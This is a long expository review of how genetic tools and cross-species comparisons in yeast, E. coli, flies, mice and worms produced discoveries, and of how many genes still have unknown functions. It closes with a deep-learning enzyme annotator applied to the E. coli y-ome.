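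Yeast researchers found more to study by combining gene deletions. Yeast's 6,000 genes can form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples. *High throughput mutagenesis and screening for yeast engineering* describes a collection of 23 million double-mutant strains, in which researchers found nearly a million pairs whose combined effect differed from what the single mutants predicted. Researchers won't run out of combinations to test, but they can infer little from the number of combinations about how many are worth knowing.

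The collection also had peculiarities that affected results, so some of what researchers found with the new tool reflected the tool rather than yeast biology. Acton, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections*, report that 76 per cent of yeast gene annotations come from one genetic background. Three separate screens listed the genes that yeast needs for respiration, and only about half the genes on each list appeared on all three. Giaever and Nislow mention 96 strains from a single plate that all carried the same unwanted mutation in a DNA-repair gene.

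*E. coli* researchers copied the idea. In *Construction of Escherichia coli K-12 in-frame, single-gene knockout mutants*, Baba, Ara and colleagues (2006) tried to delete 4,288 genes and succeeded with 3,985. After corrections, the collection has 3,864 strains, according to *High-Throughput Screening Method Using Escherichia coli Keio Mutants*. Within five years, another group had grown the strains in more than 300 conditions, recorded over 10,000 effects and suggested functions for some genes whose roles were unknown, according to *ChemGAPP*, a paper on software for such screens. *ChemGAPP* tested its software on the same measurements, so the data were still useful to people who had not run the experiment. But the strains can pick up further mutations as they age, and *Potential confounding mutations in Keio knockout strains* warns that these could mislead researchers.

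### Knockouts and CRISPR in the mouse

Mouse geneticists could not simply borrow the yeast method, because mammalian cells rarely put new DNA in the matching place. They also needed a way to get from an altered cell to an altered animal. Three lines of work in the 1980s solved both problems:

1. Martin Evans and others grew embryonic stem cells, which come from very early embryos and can still form any tissue.
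2. Mario Capecchi and Oliver Smithies each learned to alter a chosen gene in these cells. They used drugs to kill nearly all the cells in which the DNA had gone astray.
3. Researchers injected the altered cells into a normal embryo, which grew into a mouse made of both kinds of cell. If some of its sperm came from the altered cells, two more generations of breeding gave mice with both copies of the gene disabled.

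The first knockout mice appeared in 1989. For the first time, biologists could choose any mammalian gene and see what happens to an animal without it. By 2007, when Capecchi, Evans and Smithies won a Nobel Prize, researchers had knocked out more than 10,000 mouse genes, about half the total.

Some results surprised researchers. The gene *Src* was famous for its link to cancer, and its product is abundant in the brain and in blood platelets. But in 1991 Philippe Soriano and his colleagues found that mice without the gene had overly dense bones, because the cells that break down old bone did not work properly. The mice had no obvious defects in their brains or platelets. Other knockouts seemed almost healthy, often because a related gene could do the same job. These mice disappointed people at first, but they showed how much spare capacity an animal has.

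Researchers began using CRISPR to edit mouse genes in 2013. They make a short guide RNA that matches the target gene and inject it into a fertilized egg, along with instructions for making Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA where the guide binds. The cell often repairs the cut with a mistake that disables the gene. Researchers don't have to grow stem cells or breed from mice made partly from those cells. Rudolf Jaenisch's group disabled both copies of two genes at once in about 80 per cent of the mice they produced.

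For many mouse laboratories, Cas9 mainly made an existing experiment faster. In the fixed-pool model, it let a laboratory make a larger share of the remaining findings each year, but added less to the pool than the first knockouts did. It also had new uses. In 2019, Michelle Chan, Jonathan Weissman and their colleagues used Cas9 to make small random scars in marker DNA while mouse embryos grew. Cells that share a scar usually inherited it from the same ancestor, so the group could reconstruct a family tree of the embryo's cells.

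### Maps of the brain

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, a map meant to include every neuron and its connections. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts at which one neuron signals to another. Earlier researchers had cut the brain into about 7,000 very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent roughly 33 years of combined working time correcting its mistakes. The consortium sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types, and over 4,500 of these were new, which gave researchers more to study.

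Biologists had studied the fly brain for decades, but about half of its cell types were still unknown to them. An earlier map covered only part of the brain, so researchers could not trace many connections to their ends. With a map of the whole brain, they could follow a signal from the sense organs to the neurons that control movement. Philip Shiu and his colleagues did this for feeding by building a computer simulation from the map, activating its sugar-sensing neurons, and noting which other neurons responded. They then tested some of the simulation's predictions by switching neurons on and off in living flies, and most were right.

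Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, built a model of the fly's motion-vision circuits from connectome data. They trained it to detect movement without using any recordings from neurons. The model's activity agreed with 26 earlier experimental studies. This suggests that wiring carries much of the information needed to predict neural activity, at least in a circuit whose task biologists already know.

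More maps followed in 2025. One covers the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) of a single female, which lets researchers trace circuits between the brain and the legs. Another covers the whole central nervous system of a male, with about 167,000 neurons. Comparing this map with one of the female brain allowed researchers to calculate that neurons of types that differ between the sexes, or exist only in males, make up about 5 per cent of the male's central brain.

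In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. In 1979, Francis Crick had given the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, along with the activity of all its neurons, as an example of something it was useless to ask for. The project came fairly close, because it also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, before slicing the tissue. The researchers found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, even across layers and areas. Earlier studies had seen this mostly between close neighbours.

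A wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers often use the number of synapses between two neurons as a substitute, but synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. The images also don't directly show which chemicals a neuron releases or how its targets react. Shiu's group had to rely on software that predicts the main chemical from the synapse's appearance. The fly map also leaves out most direct electrical connections and the signalling molecules that drift between cells without a synapse.

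Biologists were still learning how neurons communicate in the roundworm *C. elegans* decades after mapping them. They published a map of the connections among its 302 neurons in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues activated the neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what biologists would predict from the map, partly because of molecules released outside synapses.

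### Did the tools cause the discoveries?

Each of these tools was followed by discoveries that would have been impossible without it. This is good evidence that tools make particular findings possible, but weaker evidence that they increase the total number of discoveries. A fly laboratory that takes up GAL4 stops doing something else, and a list of GAL4 discoveries leaves out whatever the laboratory would have found otherwise. Measuring a burst of discoveries requires counting output before and after the tool arrived and comparing the change with that in similar work the tool did not affect.

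In 2016 Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and their colleagues published a study of research on two important kinds of engineered mouse. One kind lets researchers delete a gene in a chosen tissue, and the other readily develops cancer. DuPont controlled the patents on both, and in 1998 and 1999 it reached agreements with the NIH that made the mice much easier for academics to use. Murray and her colleagues compared later papers that built on these mice with papers that built on other laboratory mice, for which the rules had not changed. Research on the newly available mice grew faster, especially because of scientists who were new to them, and the topics became more varied.

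The study measures the effect of easier access to a tool, not of its invention, and it counts papers instead of discoveries. But it suggests that Rubin and Spradling's decision to share P-element transfer early was important. They could have kept the method to themselves for six to eight months, until their papers came out, but they sent it to other laboratories straight away. Several had confirmed that it worked by publication.

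Papers reporting on a yeast gene for the first time became less frequent after the yeast genome's publication in 1996. This is the strongest case against the claim that new tools cause bursts of discovery.

Earlier research and large scientific communities also helped produce new tools. Fly geneticists discovered P elements because they had been crossing wild and laboratory flies for years and noticed that something was wrong. Rubin's test of P elements used the gene *white*, which Morgan's group had started working on in 1910. Hogness chose the fly partly for its existing genetics. The yeast deletion project needed a complete genome and a group of laboratories willing to share the work, and hundreds of people helped correct the fly connectome. Large communities get more tools, and they would probably have made more discoveries than small ones even without those tools.

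CRISPR editing works in many species that never had a large research community, and it removed the need for a century of collected mutants. In 2017 two groups used it in ants, which had almost no history of genetics, to disable a gene that ants need for smell. The mutant ants wandered away from their nestmates, and parts of their brains failed to develop normally. This was surprising, because flies with the same gene disabled have largely normal brains. But researchers still needed an animal they could breed. In most ant species only the queens reproduce, and they are hard to breed in a laboratory, so one group chose a species that reproduces without mating, and the other chose a species whose workers can turn into egg-layers.

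## Results that came from comparing species

The result in ants was surprising only because fly researchers had disabled the same gene more than a decade earlier.

Such comparisons rely on shared descent. If ants and flies inherited a gene from a common ancestor, and neither can do well without it, natural selection will have removed most of the mutations that damage it. Two similar genes are therefore likely to do similar jobs, an idea that *From beer to breadboards*, a review of yeast research, calls the ortholog–function hypothesis. It doesn't always hold, since a gene can duplicate and one copy can take on a new function. But it applies even between distantly related species. More than 2,000 yeast genes, about 30 per cent of the total, have human orthologs, according to *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* (Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues, 2022).

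Comparison between species makes a well-studied organism more valuable. Someone who finds an unfamiliar human gene can look up its ortholog in yeast or flies and may find decades of work on mutants.

### The homeobox

In the early 1980s Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel isolated *Antennapedia*, a gene whose mutations can give a fly legs in place of antennae. Single strands of DNA stick to strands with a matching sequence, so the group used part of this gene as a probe to search for similar genes. The probe also stuck to a neighbouring gene involved in making segments, and to one of the genes whose mutations produced Edward Lewis's four-winged flies. Matthew Scott and Amy Weiner in Indiana independently found the same shared sequence. The sequence, now called the homeobox, is about 180 base pairs long and encodes the part of the protein that binds to DNA.

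In 1984 William McGinnis and his colleagues in Basel tested a fruit fly homeobox probe on DNA from other animals. It bound to DNA from earthworms, frogs, chickens, mice and humans. The same year, the groups of Walter Gehring and Eddy De Robertis isolated a frog gene with a homeobox. Few biologists had expected insects and vertebrates to share this sequence, because they build their bodies so differently.

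A similar sequence is only weak evidence that two genes do a similar job, but stronger evidence followed. By 1989 researchers had found that these genes lie in the same order in mice as in flies, and that in both animals this order matches the order of the body parts they affect. In 1990 McGinnis's group switched on a mouse homeobox gene throughout developing flies, and legs began to form in place of antennae. In 2003 Deneen Wellik and Mario Capecchi disabled three related homeobox genes in mice, which then grew ribs on the vertebrae of the lower back, so that one region of the body developed like another, as in Lewis's flies.

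A mouse gene inserted into a fly produced fly legs rather than mouse legs. Flies and mice use the same system to distinguish regions of the body as they develop, but studying flies can't show how a mouse forms a rib.

### A human gene in fission yeast

Paul Nurse got the idea of looking for cell-division genes from Hartwell's screen in baker's yeast. He chose fission yeast, a rod-shaped and only distantly related species. It has no buds to measure, so he borrowed a method from research on bacteria. In *Fission yeast cell cycle mutants and the logic of eukaryotic cell cycle*, Nurse (2020) recalls reading that *E. coli* mutants that can't divide grow into long filaments, and deciding to look for unusually long yeast cells.

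One of the genes Paul Nurse found in fission yeast, *cdc2*, seemed to control when a cell divides. Some *cdc2* mutants could not divide at all, while others divided too early, when they were still small. In 1982 his group put pieces of baker's yeast DNA into the mutants that could not divide. The piece that let them divide contained *CDC28*, a gene from Hartwell's screen.

Nurse moved to a London cancer institute in 1984, where some colleagues couldn't see what yeast had to do with cancer, according to Cancer Research UK's *From yeast to sea urchins* (2014). There he and Melanie Lee looked for a human version of the gene, as Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, reported:

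1. They took a large collection of DNA copies of human messenger RNAs, in a form that yeast cells could use.
2. They put the collection into fission yeast with a *cdc2* mutation that stops division in the warm.
3. They warmed the cells, kept the colonies that grew, and recovered the human DNA from them.

One human gene restored cell division in yeast. Nurse recalls in *A Journey in science* that its protein matched the yeast protein at more than 60 per cent of positions and differed in length by a single amino acid. Humans and yeast had been evolving separately for up to 1.5 billion years.

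The experiment selected the human gene by its function, so a gene that merely looked similar would have failed. It also connected separate lines of research. Frog researchers had spent years trying to purify a substance that makes egg cells divide, and in 1988 two groups found that it contained the frog version of the protein this gene encodes. Nurse had named his small mutants "wee", and by 2017, according to Duronio and colleagues, researchers were treating cancer patients with experimental drugs that block the human counterpart of one of the "wee" genes.

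### Toll: from embryos to immunity

Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Kathryn Anderson studied the gene *Toll* for its role in forming the back and belly of fly embryos. If the mother lacks a working copy, her embryos develop back tissue all the way around. The Toll protein, a receptor in the cell membrane, starts a chain of signals that leads a protein called Dorsal to switch on genes in the nucleus. Dorsal turned out to be related to NF-κB, which switches on immune genes in mammals.

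In Strasbourg, Jules Hoffmann's group was studying how flies survive infections without antibodies. The control regions of the fly's defence genes contained sites like those NF-κB binds, so the group tested mutant flies from the work on embryos. In 1996 Bruno Lemaitre, Hoffmann and their colleagues reported that adult flies with a faulty Toll pathway made very little of an antifungal substance. Most died within days of a fungal infection that normal flies usually survived.

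A year later Ruslan Medzhitov and Charles Janeway described a human relative of Toll. A permanently active version of it switched on NF-κB and genes for inflammation in human cells, but they didn't know what normally activates the receptor. Bruce Beutler's group found out in 1998 by mapping a mutation in mice that did not react to lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer surface of many bacteria. The damaged gene, *Tlr4*, encoded the mouse version of the same receptor.

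Immunologists learned from the fly work what sort of gene to look for and what signals it might send, but that work did not by itself reveal how human immunity works. Beutler's group could probably have found the mouse gene without it. The receptors also work differently. Fly Toll responds to a protein the fly makes, whereas the mammalian receptor helps detect the bacterial molecule.

Duronio and colleagues illustrate the effect on immunology with PubMed searches. For 1980, "innate immunity", the kind that doesn't depend on earlier exposure, returned 1,285 results, compared with 2,860 for "adaptive immunity". For 2017 the numbers were 4,423 and 2,658. Changing terminology could explain some of this large shift.

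### Replacing yeast genes one by one

In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and their colleagues systematically tested how often human genes work in yeast, which famous cases can't show because failures tend to be forgotten. They chose genes that yeast can't live without and that each have a single clear human ortholog. For each one, they added the human gene, shut down or removed the yeast gene, and checked whether the cells still grew.

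They got clear results for 414 genes, and the human version worked for 176 of them, or 43 per cent. Including earlier published tests raised the share to 47 per cent. The results varied greatly between groups of genes:

| Genes | Tested | Replaced by the human gene |
|---|---|---|
| Making sterols, such as cholesterol | 19 | 17 |
| Parts of the proteasome, which breaks down proteins | 28 | 21 |
| Three complexes that fold proteins or help start DNA copying | 13 | 0 |
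| All genes, including earlier published tests | 424 | 200 |

For most pairs of human and yeast proteins, similarity was a poor guide to whether the human protein could replace the yeast one. The other proteins it had to work with were a better guide. One human proteasome part failed in yeast until researchers changed a single amino acid, which apparently let it fit the yeast proteins around it. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that the two proteins do different jobs.

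Many yeast genes have several human relatives. Laurent, Garge and colleagues tested 130 of these genes in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* (2020) and found at least one working human replacement for 52, or 40 per cent. Usually only some of a gene's human relatives worked.

These percentages apply only to essential yeast genes with recognizable human relatives. Even so, a remarkable number of human genes can keep a yeast cell alive, which strengthens the case for using yeast to study them. By 2022, according to Kachroo and colleagues, researchers had found human replacements for 386 essential yeast genes, 157 of them linked to inherited disease.

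Sometimes a group of genes survives in different species but serves a different purpose in each. Yeast maintains its cell wall with some of the same genes that vertebrates use to grow blood vessels. Marcotte's group reasoned that a drug acting on these genes in yeast might also affect blood vessels, and reported in 2012 that thiabendazole, an old antifungal drug, has this effect. Although yeast has no blood vessels, the comparison let biologists use old records of yeast genes to study them.

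### Testing patients' mutations

Doctors who sequence the genome of a patient with an unexplained disease often find several rare variants, any of which might be the cause. If only one or two people in the world are known to have a variant, statistics are of little help. Since 2015 the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, funded by the NIH, has sent some of these variants to laboratories that test them in flies and other animals.

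In a typical test, fly researchers disable a fly gene and use GAL4 to switch on its human counterpart. If the normal human gene rescues the fly and the patient's version doesn't, the variant probably damages the protein. In 2017 Hsiao-Tuan Chao, Hugo Bellen, Michael Wangler and their colleagues used flies to test *EBF3* variants from three people with delayed development and intellectual disability. The variants were harmful in flies. Two other groups described more patients with *EBF3* mutations at about the same time, which makes the diagnosis much more convincing than the fly test alone would.

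The network reported in 2018 that it had diagnosed 132 of the first 382 people it fully evaluated and had defined 31 new syndromes. Most of the diagnoses came from sequencing, so fly research can't be credited with all of them. In 2021 Dustin Baldridge and colleagues in the network estimated that between 6,000 and 13,000 human disease genes remained undiscovered. If that is roughly right, this work could occupy fly laboratories for many years.

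Researchers can test variants in much larger numbers in yeast. They put thousands of mutated copies of a human gene into yeast that depends on that gene and grow the cells together, as they do with the deletion strains. Variants that become rare are probably harmful. Kachroo and colleagues point out that the method can miss variants that make a protein overactive. In one such experiment, yeast grew well with overactive versions of a human enzyme, so those versions looked normal.

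### Wild relatives of laboratory strains

Biologists can also compare members of the same species. For decades, nearly all research on the roundworm *C. elegans* used one strain from a compost heap in Bristol. *The wild frontier of model organism research* (Dinneen, 2021) reports that only 36 strains were available in 2001, but that Erik Andersen's collection at Northwestern University had more than 1,000 by 2021.

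In 2017 Andersen's group gave etoposide, a cancer drug, to different strains of worm and found that some wild strains were much more sensitive than others. Researchers studying only laboratory worms would have missed this variation. The group traced the difference to one gene, whose protein helps unwind DNA. Humans have two versions of this protein, which differ from each other at the position corresponding to the one that varies among the worms. This may help explain why the drug harms some tissues more than others.

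Wild strains can also show that the reference strain is unusual in important ways. A 2018 study of 1,011 yeast strains, from sources as varied as oak trees and French bakeries, confirmed this for yeast. Most of the other strains, for example, have two sets of chromosomes, while the reference strain has one.

*E. coli* has been sequenced so often that researchers can ask what each new strain adds. *The evolution of metabolic networks of E. coli* compared 16 genomes in 2011 and found that each added 806 new genes on average, though the number fell as the comparison included more genomes. In *Annotating the pangenome reveals the diversity in the genetic basis*, Ardalani, Phaneuf and colleagues (2026) used 2,377 genomes to study metabolism, the chemical reactions that cells use to live and grow. They sorted the metabolic genes into 13,515 groups by similarity. Of these groups, 11,866 were rare,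 meaning that fewer than 6.8 per cent of strains had them, but only 35 of the 2,753 reactions were rare.

Most of the rare groups, 8,703, were broken genes. Another 3,055 contained working genes, apparently acquired from other bacteria, for reactions the species could already perform, and only 108 added a new reaction. The researchers suggest that strains often lose a gene and later pick up a replacement. *Identification of specific metabolic capacities*, a separate study, found a similar contrast between 37,236 gene families and 3,023 reactions.

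Biologists keep finding new genes in *E. coli*, but very few of the metabolic ones add a reaction, so whether the species looks nearly used up depends on which they count. The method makes new reactions hard to find, however, because researchers identified reactions mainly by matching genes to databases of known ones, and could easily miss a gene for a reaction that nobody has described. Most *E. coli* genes are also outside metabolism, and public collections have too many strains from patients and too few from the wider environment.

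Rare genes can still matter to the strains that have them. In *Rare metabolic gene essentiality is a determinant of microniche adaptation* (2025), Ardalani, Phaneuf and colleagues simulated removing genes from *E. coli* in conditions resembling faeces, blood serum and urine. Their computer models predicted that 9.4 per cent of rare metabolic genes were essential in at least one of these environments, and that 41 per cent of strains depended on at least one such gene. The group checked its models' predictions against laboratory data for only 12 strains.

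### Do a few species give a misleading picture?

The biologist Jessica Bolker has long argued that relying on a few standard species can mislead biologists, most prominently in a 2012 *Nature* article, *There's more to life than rats and flies*. Biologists favour animals that develop quickly and reliably under constant laboratory conditions. These animals' development may depend least on their surroundings, so studying them could lead biologists to underestimate the environment's influence. Sarah Farris, a neurobiologist quoted by Dinneen, compares the standard species to a zoom lens, which gives a very sharp picture of a very small area.

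A biologist who took the gene *bicoid* as a guide to animal development would have been badly misled. The gene is central to how a fruit fly makes its head, but most insects don't have it, and it seems to have arisen within one branch of the flies. Its protein can spread through the early fruit fly embryo because the embryo has many nuclei but no membranes between them, which is also unusual among animals.

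Duronio and colleagues reply to a related criticism, that human cells grown in the laboratory will make simple organisms unnecessary. They regard simple organisms as tools for making discoveries, which researchers can then test in human cells. On this view, a finding in flies is a starting point for further research, and one like *bicoid* does little harm as long as somebody checks other species. Biologists also discovered the homeobox in flies, and checking other species showed that it was widespread. They could not have learned from flies alone which of the two findings would apply to other animals.

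Checking results in other animals is a good answer to the worry about false generalizations, but it doesn't help researchers study traits that the standard species lack, such as a salamander's ability to regrow a leg. Even close relatives can be unreliable guides, since many drugs that work in mice fail in humans. Bolker's objection is therefore stronger against spending nearly all the money on a few species than against continuing to study them.

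Mark Johnston, a yeast geneticist who helped sequence the first yeast genome, told Dinneen that biologists can learn much about evolution from wild strains. But he expects them to learn details, because he thinks they have already worked out most of the general principles of how cells function. Ian Baldwin, an ecologist who edited a series of papers on the natural history of model organisms, thinks the details are the important part, because they show how living things cope with different environments.

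## Inventories of genes whose function is unknown

Johnston and Baldwin disagree about how much the remaining details matter, and nobody can count details in general. The total number of findings in the fixed-pool model, N, is a guess. But biologists know fairly well how many genes there are, so they can count those whose function is unknown and estimate how much of this narrower pool is left.

### Counting the unknown genes of E. coli

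In 1998, a year after the *E. coli* genome sequence appeared, Kenneth Rudd proposed giving every gene of unknown function a name beginning with y. The names soon became a poor guide to which genes were still unknown, because nobody was responsible for changing them when someone discovered a function. In *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (2019), Ghatak, King and colleagues found 173 well-understood genes that still had y names and 462 poorly understood ones that didn't.

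They therefore ignored the names and looked for genes without experimental evidence of how they affect the cell:

1. They collected the entries for each gene from four databases.
2. Software searched the entries for telling words. "Hypothetical" or "predicted" suggested a poorly understood gene, and "assay" suggested that somebody had tested what its product does.
3. If the databases agreed, the gene went into the matching category. For 334 genes the researchers had to read the entries and the literature and decide for themselves.

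Of 4,623 genes, 2,803 were well understood and 1,600 (34.6 per cent) belonged to the y-ome. The remaining 220 had either been disabled by mutations or were no longer considered genes.

The y-ome is the set of genes that fail a strict test for known function. It includes *yihA*, which cells need to divide normally, because the databases didn't explain how the gene contributes. The group found at least some information on all but 111 of the 1,600 genes in the set.

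EcoCyc, the most detailed *E. coli* database, has since added a middle category, "partially characterized". *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (Moore, Caspi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 738 genes, or 15.5 per cent, are now "uncharacterized". That is 862 fewer than in 2019, but nearly all of the fall comes from moving roughly 800 genes, about half of the old y-ome, into the new category. New experiments may have contributed to some of these moves. About a third of the genome still lacks a full explanation.

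Other groups have used other rules:

| Count | What makes a gene unknown | Unknown genes |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2009 | A y name, no known pathway and no firm description | 1,431 of 4,225 |
| EcoliNet database, 2015 | No experimental evidence linking it to a biological process | about 2,000 |
| COMBREX database | No experimentally verified function | 1,804 of 4,182 |
| Ghatak and colleagues, 2019 | No experimental evidence of how it affects the cell | 1,600 of 4,623 |
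| Moore and colleagues, 2024 | Neither well nor partially characterized | 738 |

Between a sixth and nearly half of *E. coli*'s genes have no known function, depending on how biologists define "unknown." A drop in that share from one study to the next therefore means little unless both used the same definition.

The share of *E. coli* genes with a known function has risen slowly. *A functional update of the Escherichia coli K-12 genome*, an early revision of the gene list, found that biologists had characterized 48.9 per cent of the genome's protein units. By the time of Ghatak's count, they understood about 61 per cent of genes. The September 2025 release notes in EcoCyc's *Update History* include new information on seven y-genes, and Vaccaro, Mengoni and Fagorzi (2026), in *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, still give 738 as the latest estimate of the number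 of genes whose function is unknown.

### A missed forecast in yeast

When biologists sequenced the first yeast chromosome in 1992, they found five genes they had missed for every one they had already mapped. *Hidden in plain sight* (Wood, Lock and colleagues, 2019) reports that most biologists had assumed few yeast proteins remained to be found. In 1996 the complete genome showed that more than half of yeast's genes had no known role.

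Progress was fast at first. In 2007 Lourdes Peña-Castillo and Timothy Hughes found that more than 1,000 yeast genes were still uncharacterized, and they estimated from the trend that biologists would have a nearly complete list of functions by about 2020. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023) reported in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* that the *Saccharomyces* Genome Database still listed 932 genes for proteins of unknown function in June 2023.

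The list has hardly changed since. *Yeast gene of unknown function YGL081W is involved in DNA damage response*, published in 2025, reports nearly 950 genes of unknown function out of more than 6,500. The slight rise probably reflects differences in counting. The database also has a narrower class of 688 genes, according to *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*. These probably make proteins, since other species have similar genes, but nobody has confirmed this in yeast.

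Fission yeast allows a fairer comparison over time because its curators have kept the same basic definition of an unknown gene, which is one they can't link to any broad process, such as copying DNA. Wood and her colleagues counted 676 such genes in September 2018, and *PomBase in 2026* reports 616 out of 5,058 in December 2025. At that rate, it would take more than seventy years to clear the list.

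Tantoso and colleagues estimate that finding the functions of the remaining genes in baker's yeast will take about fifty more years. That estimate and an earlier one by Peña-Castillo and Hughes both extend a trend, so neither deserves much trust. Peña-Castillo and Hughes could not have foreseen how sharply the yearly number of genes entering the literature would fall around 2010.

### Why these genes are still unknown

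*Combinatorial effects of environmental parameters on transcriptional regulation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* summarizes several explanations that Peña-Castillo and Hughes considered for why some genes still had no known function. Another gene may do the same job. Losing the gene may barely affect growth, or may matter only in conditions that laboratories don't test. Some sequences listed as genes may not be genes. According to Tantoso and colleagues, Peña-Castillo and Hughes were not satisfied with any answer they found.

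There is good evidence that genes of unknown function tend to have weak effects. In *Global Functional Atlas of Escherichia coli Encompassing Previously Uncharacterized Proteins*, Hu, Janga and colleagues (2009) report that *E. coli* needs only 1.5 per cent of its uncharacterized genes to survive in standard conditions, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Wood and colleagues studied 410 fission yeast genes that have unknown functions and relatives in more distant species. Only 4.4 per cent were essential, compared with 29.2 per cent of genes with known functions. Part of this gap exists because geneticists find essential genes easily and then remove them from the list of unknowns.

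Some effects of disrupting a gene do not appear under standard laboratory conditions. Under those conditions, 3.6 per cent of the fission yeast genes of unknown function affected growth or survival when disrupted, but 26.1 per cent did when researchers added particular chemicals. Between 2016 and 2018 biologists worked out roles for 140 conserved fission yeast proteins. Of these, 44 break down or detoxify substances and 42 help to build or run membranes, while very few take part in core tasks such as cell division.

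Many genes of unknown function do have visible effects when deleted, but biologists can't interpret them. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* combined the results of many screens of the yeast deletion collection. Of the 688 genes in the narrower class, 527 had at least ten strong effects when deleted, but only 46 had a pattern clear enough to suggest a function. For most of these genes, finding more conditions in which the mutant grows badly may not help much.

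Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that many microbial genes act only when microbes meet other organisms, which they rarely do in a laboratory flask. When researchers grew a bacterium that lives with plants alongside a soil fungus, the activity of its genes of unknown function changed more than that of its other genes. The retrons of *E. coli* fit this idea, since biologists could not explain them until they added phages. But a change in activity indicates only the conditions in which a gene may be useful, and researchers still have to find out what it does.

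Low activity also makes genes easy to overlook. Ghatak and colleagues compared gene activity in 78 conditions and found that y-ome genes were generally less active than well-understood ones. They also suggest that many y-ome proteins sit in membranes, where proteins are hard to study. Database entries mention membranes for 502 y-ome genes, or 31 per cent of the y-ome, compared with 27 per cent of well-understood genes. Membranes therefore seem to explain little of why y-ome genes remain poorly understood, although the comparison is crude because well-understood genes have longer entries.

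Doubtful genes are a weak explanation for *E. coli*, since Ghatak's group had already removed the 220 most doubtful ones. Hu and colleagues also found orthologs of about 99 per cent of the uncharacterized genes in other *E. coli* strains and their close relatives, the same share as for known genes. Sequences that made nothing useful would probably have disappeared from some of those strains. Doubtful genes are a more plausible explanation for the 688 yeast genes whose proteins nobody has confirmed.

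Redundancy is harder to assess. *Structural and Functional Study of Yer067w* describes an uncharacterized yeast gene that encodes a short protein and has a close copy elsewhere in the genome. The copy may hide the effect of deleting the gene, as happens in some knockout mice, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many genes have gone undetected in screens for this reason.

Lack of effort is certainly part of the reason these genes' functions remain unknown. Thomas Stoeger, a systems biologist, told Gerhard in *Stepping Into the Unknome* that scientists often find neglected genes in large experiments but leave them out of their papers in favour of famous ones. Sean Munro, who studies such genes in Cambridge, calls working on them risky. A researcher needs a good clue before starting, and funders prefer projects that already have one.

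But a laboratory might have good reason to neglect a gene if the gene's function is one of the hard findings in the earlier model. We can't tell from the inventories which genes biologists have avoided because they are difficult and which are merely unfashionable.

### Do the neglected genes matter?

Genes are on these lists because nobody knows what they do, whether or not the answer would interest anyone. Researchers can disable a gene to find out whether it matters.

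In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and their colleagues removed genes from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that already has few, until they had a cell with little more than the genes it needed to grow at a reasonable rate. The cell has 473 genes. According to Ghatak and colleagues, 30 per cent of them had no known function, so nobody could explain a large part of what even this cell needs to live.

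The minimal cell is strong evidence that important genes can escape biologists' notice, but weak evidence of how many remain in *E. coli*, because far fewer researchers have studied *Mycoplasma* and the experiment kept only the genes the cell needed. Hu's group instead examined all the uncharacterized genes of *E. coli* and found that only 21 of the 1,431 were essential for survival.

Munro and his colleagues tested neglected genes in flies. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, built a database that gives each family of related proteins a "knownness" score, based on how much biologists have recorded about its best-understood member. They then chose genes with very low scores that both flies and humans have and that most other animals share. Flies suit this test partly because they have fewer duplicate genes than humans, so a related gene is less likely to take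 over. The screen had three stages:

1. They used GAL4 to turn on RNA interference throughout the fly, silencing one gene at a time, and recorded whether the flies survived to adulthood.
2. They tested the genes that flies could live without for effects on fertility, wing growth, climbing, damaged proteins and resistance to stress.
3. They disabled a few of the most interesting genes with CRISPR to check the results.

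At first, silencing 162 of 358 genes killed all or most of the flies. Then other researchers discovered that many strains in the collection had the silencing DNA at a site where it caused serious defects by itself. The group removed those strains, which left 260 genes. Silencing 62 of them, or 24 per cent, still killed all or most of the flies. Munro told Gerhard that fly geneticists were quite surprised, because they had assumed a century of screens had found everything important.

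Among the other 198 genes, 12 affected male fertility. Five of those were relatives of human genes that cause a disease of cilia, the tiny beating hairs that move fluid and sperm. Other researchers found several of the human links while the screen was under way, which is good evidence that the screen could pick out important genes. The most striking case was *CG11103*. When the group deleted it in mothers, their embryos grew too much nervous tissue, a sign of faulty Notch signalling, through which neighbouring cells influence each other's fate. Biologists had studied Notch for decades without finding this gene.

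The 24 per cent figure may overstate how many genes of unknown function are essential. When the group checked four fertility genes with CRISPR, only two had the expected effect, and the other two results were probably artefacts of the silencing method. The group also chose genes that most animals have kept, which are more likely to matter than a typical gene on the list. Even if half of the 62 lethal results were false, though, about 12 per cent of these neglected genes would be essential to a fly. Some of the unexplained genes are clearly important, but the share is probably smaller in the full inventories.

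Testing 260 genes took "much, much longer than we hoped", Munro told Gerhard, partly because researchers left and others had to take over. At the end, many of the genes had a known effect but no known mechanism, so they would still count as unknown under Ghatak's strict rule.

### Can computers fill in the rest?

Biologists infer most gene functions by using computers to match new proteins to similar ones that somebody has tested. This method can't identify a function that nobody has described, and it often fails for families of similar proteins that do different things.

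Machine learning might do better. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* describes DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts the reaction an enzyme speeds up and labels it with an EC number, a standard four-part code in which each part narrows down the reaction. The researchers applied it to 1,569 proteins from the *E. coli* y-ome and got predictions for 464. They tested three of these in the laboratory and reported that all three proteins had the predicted activity.

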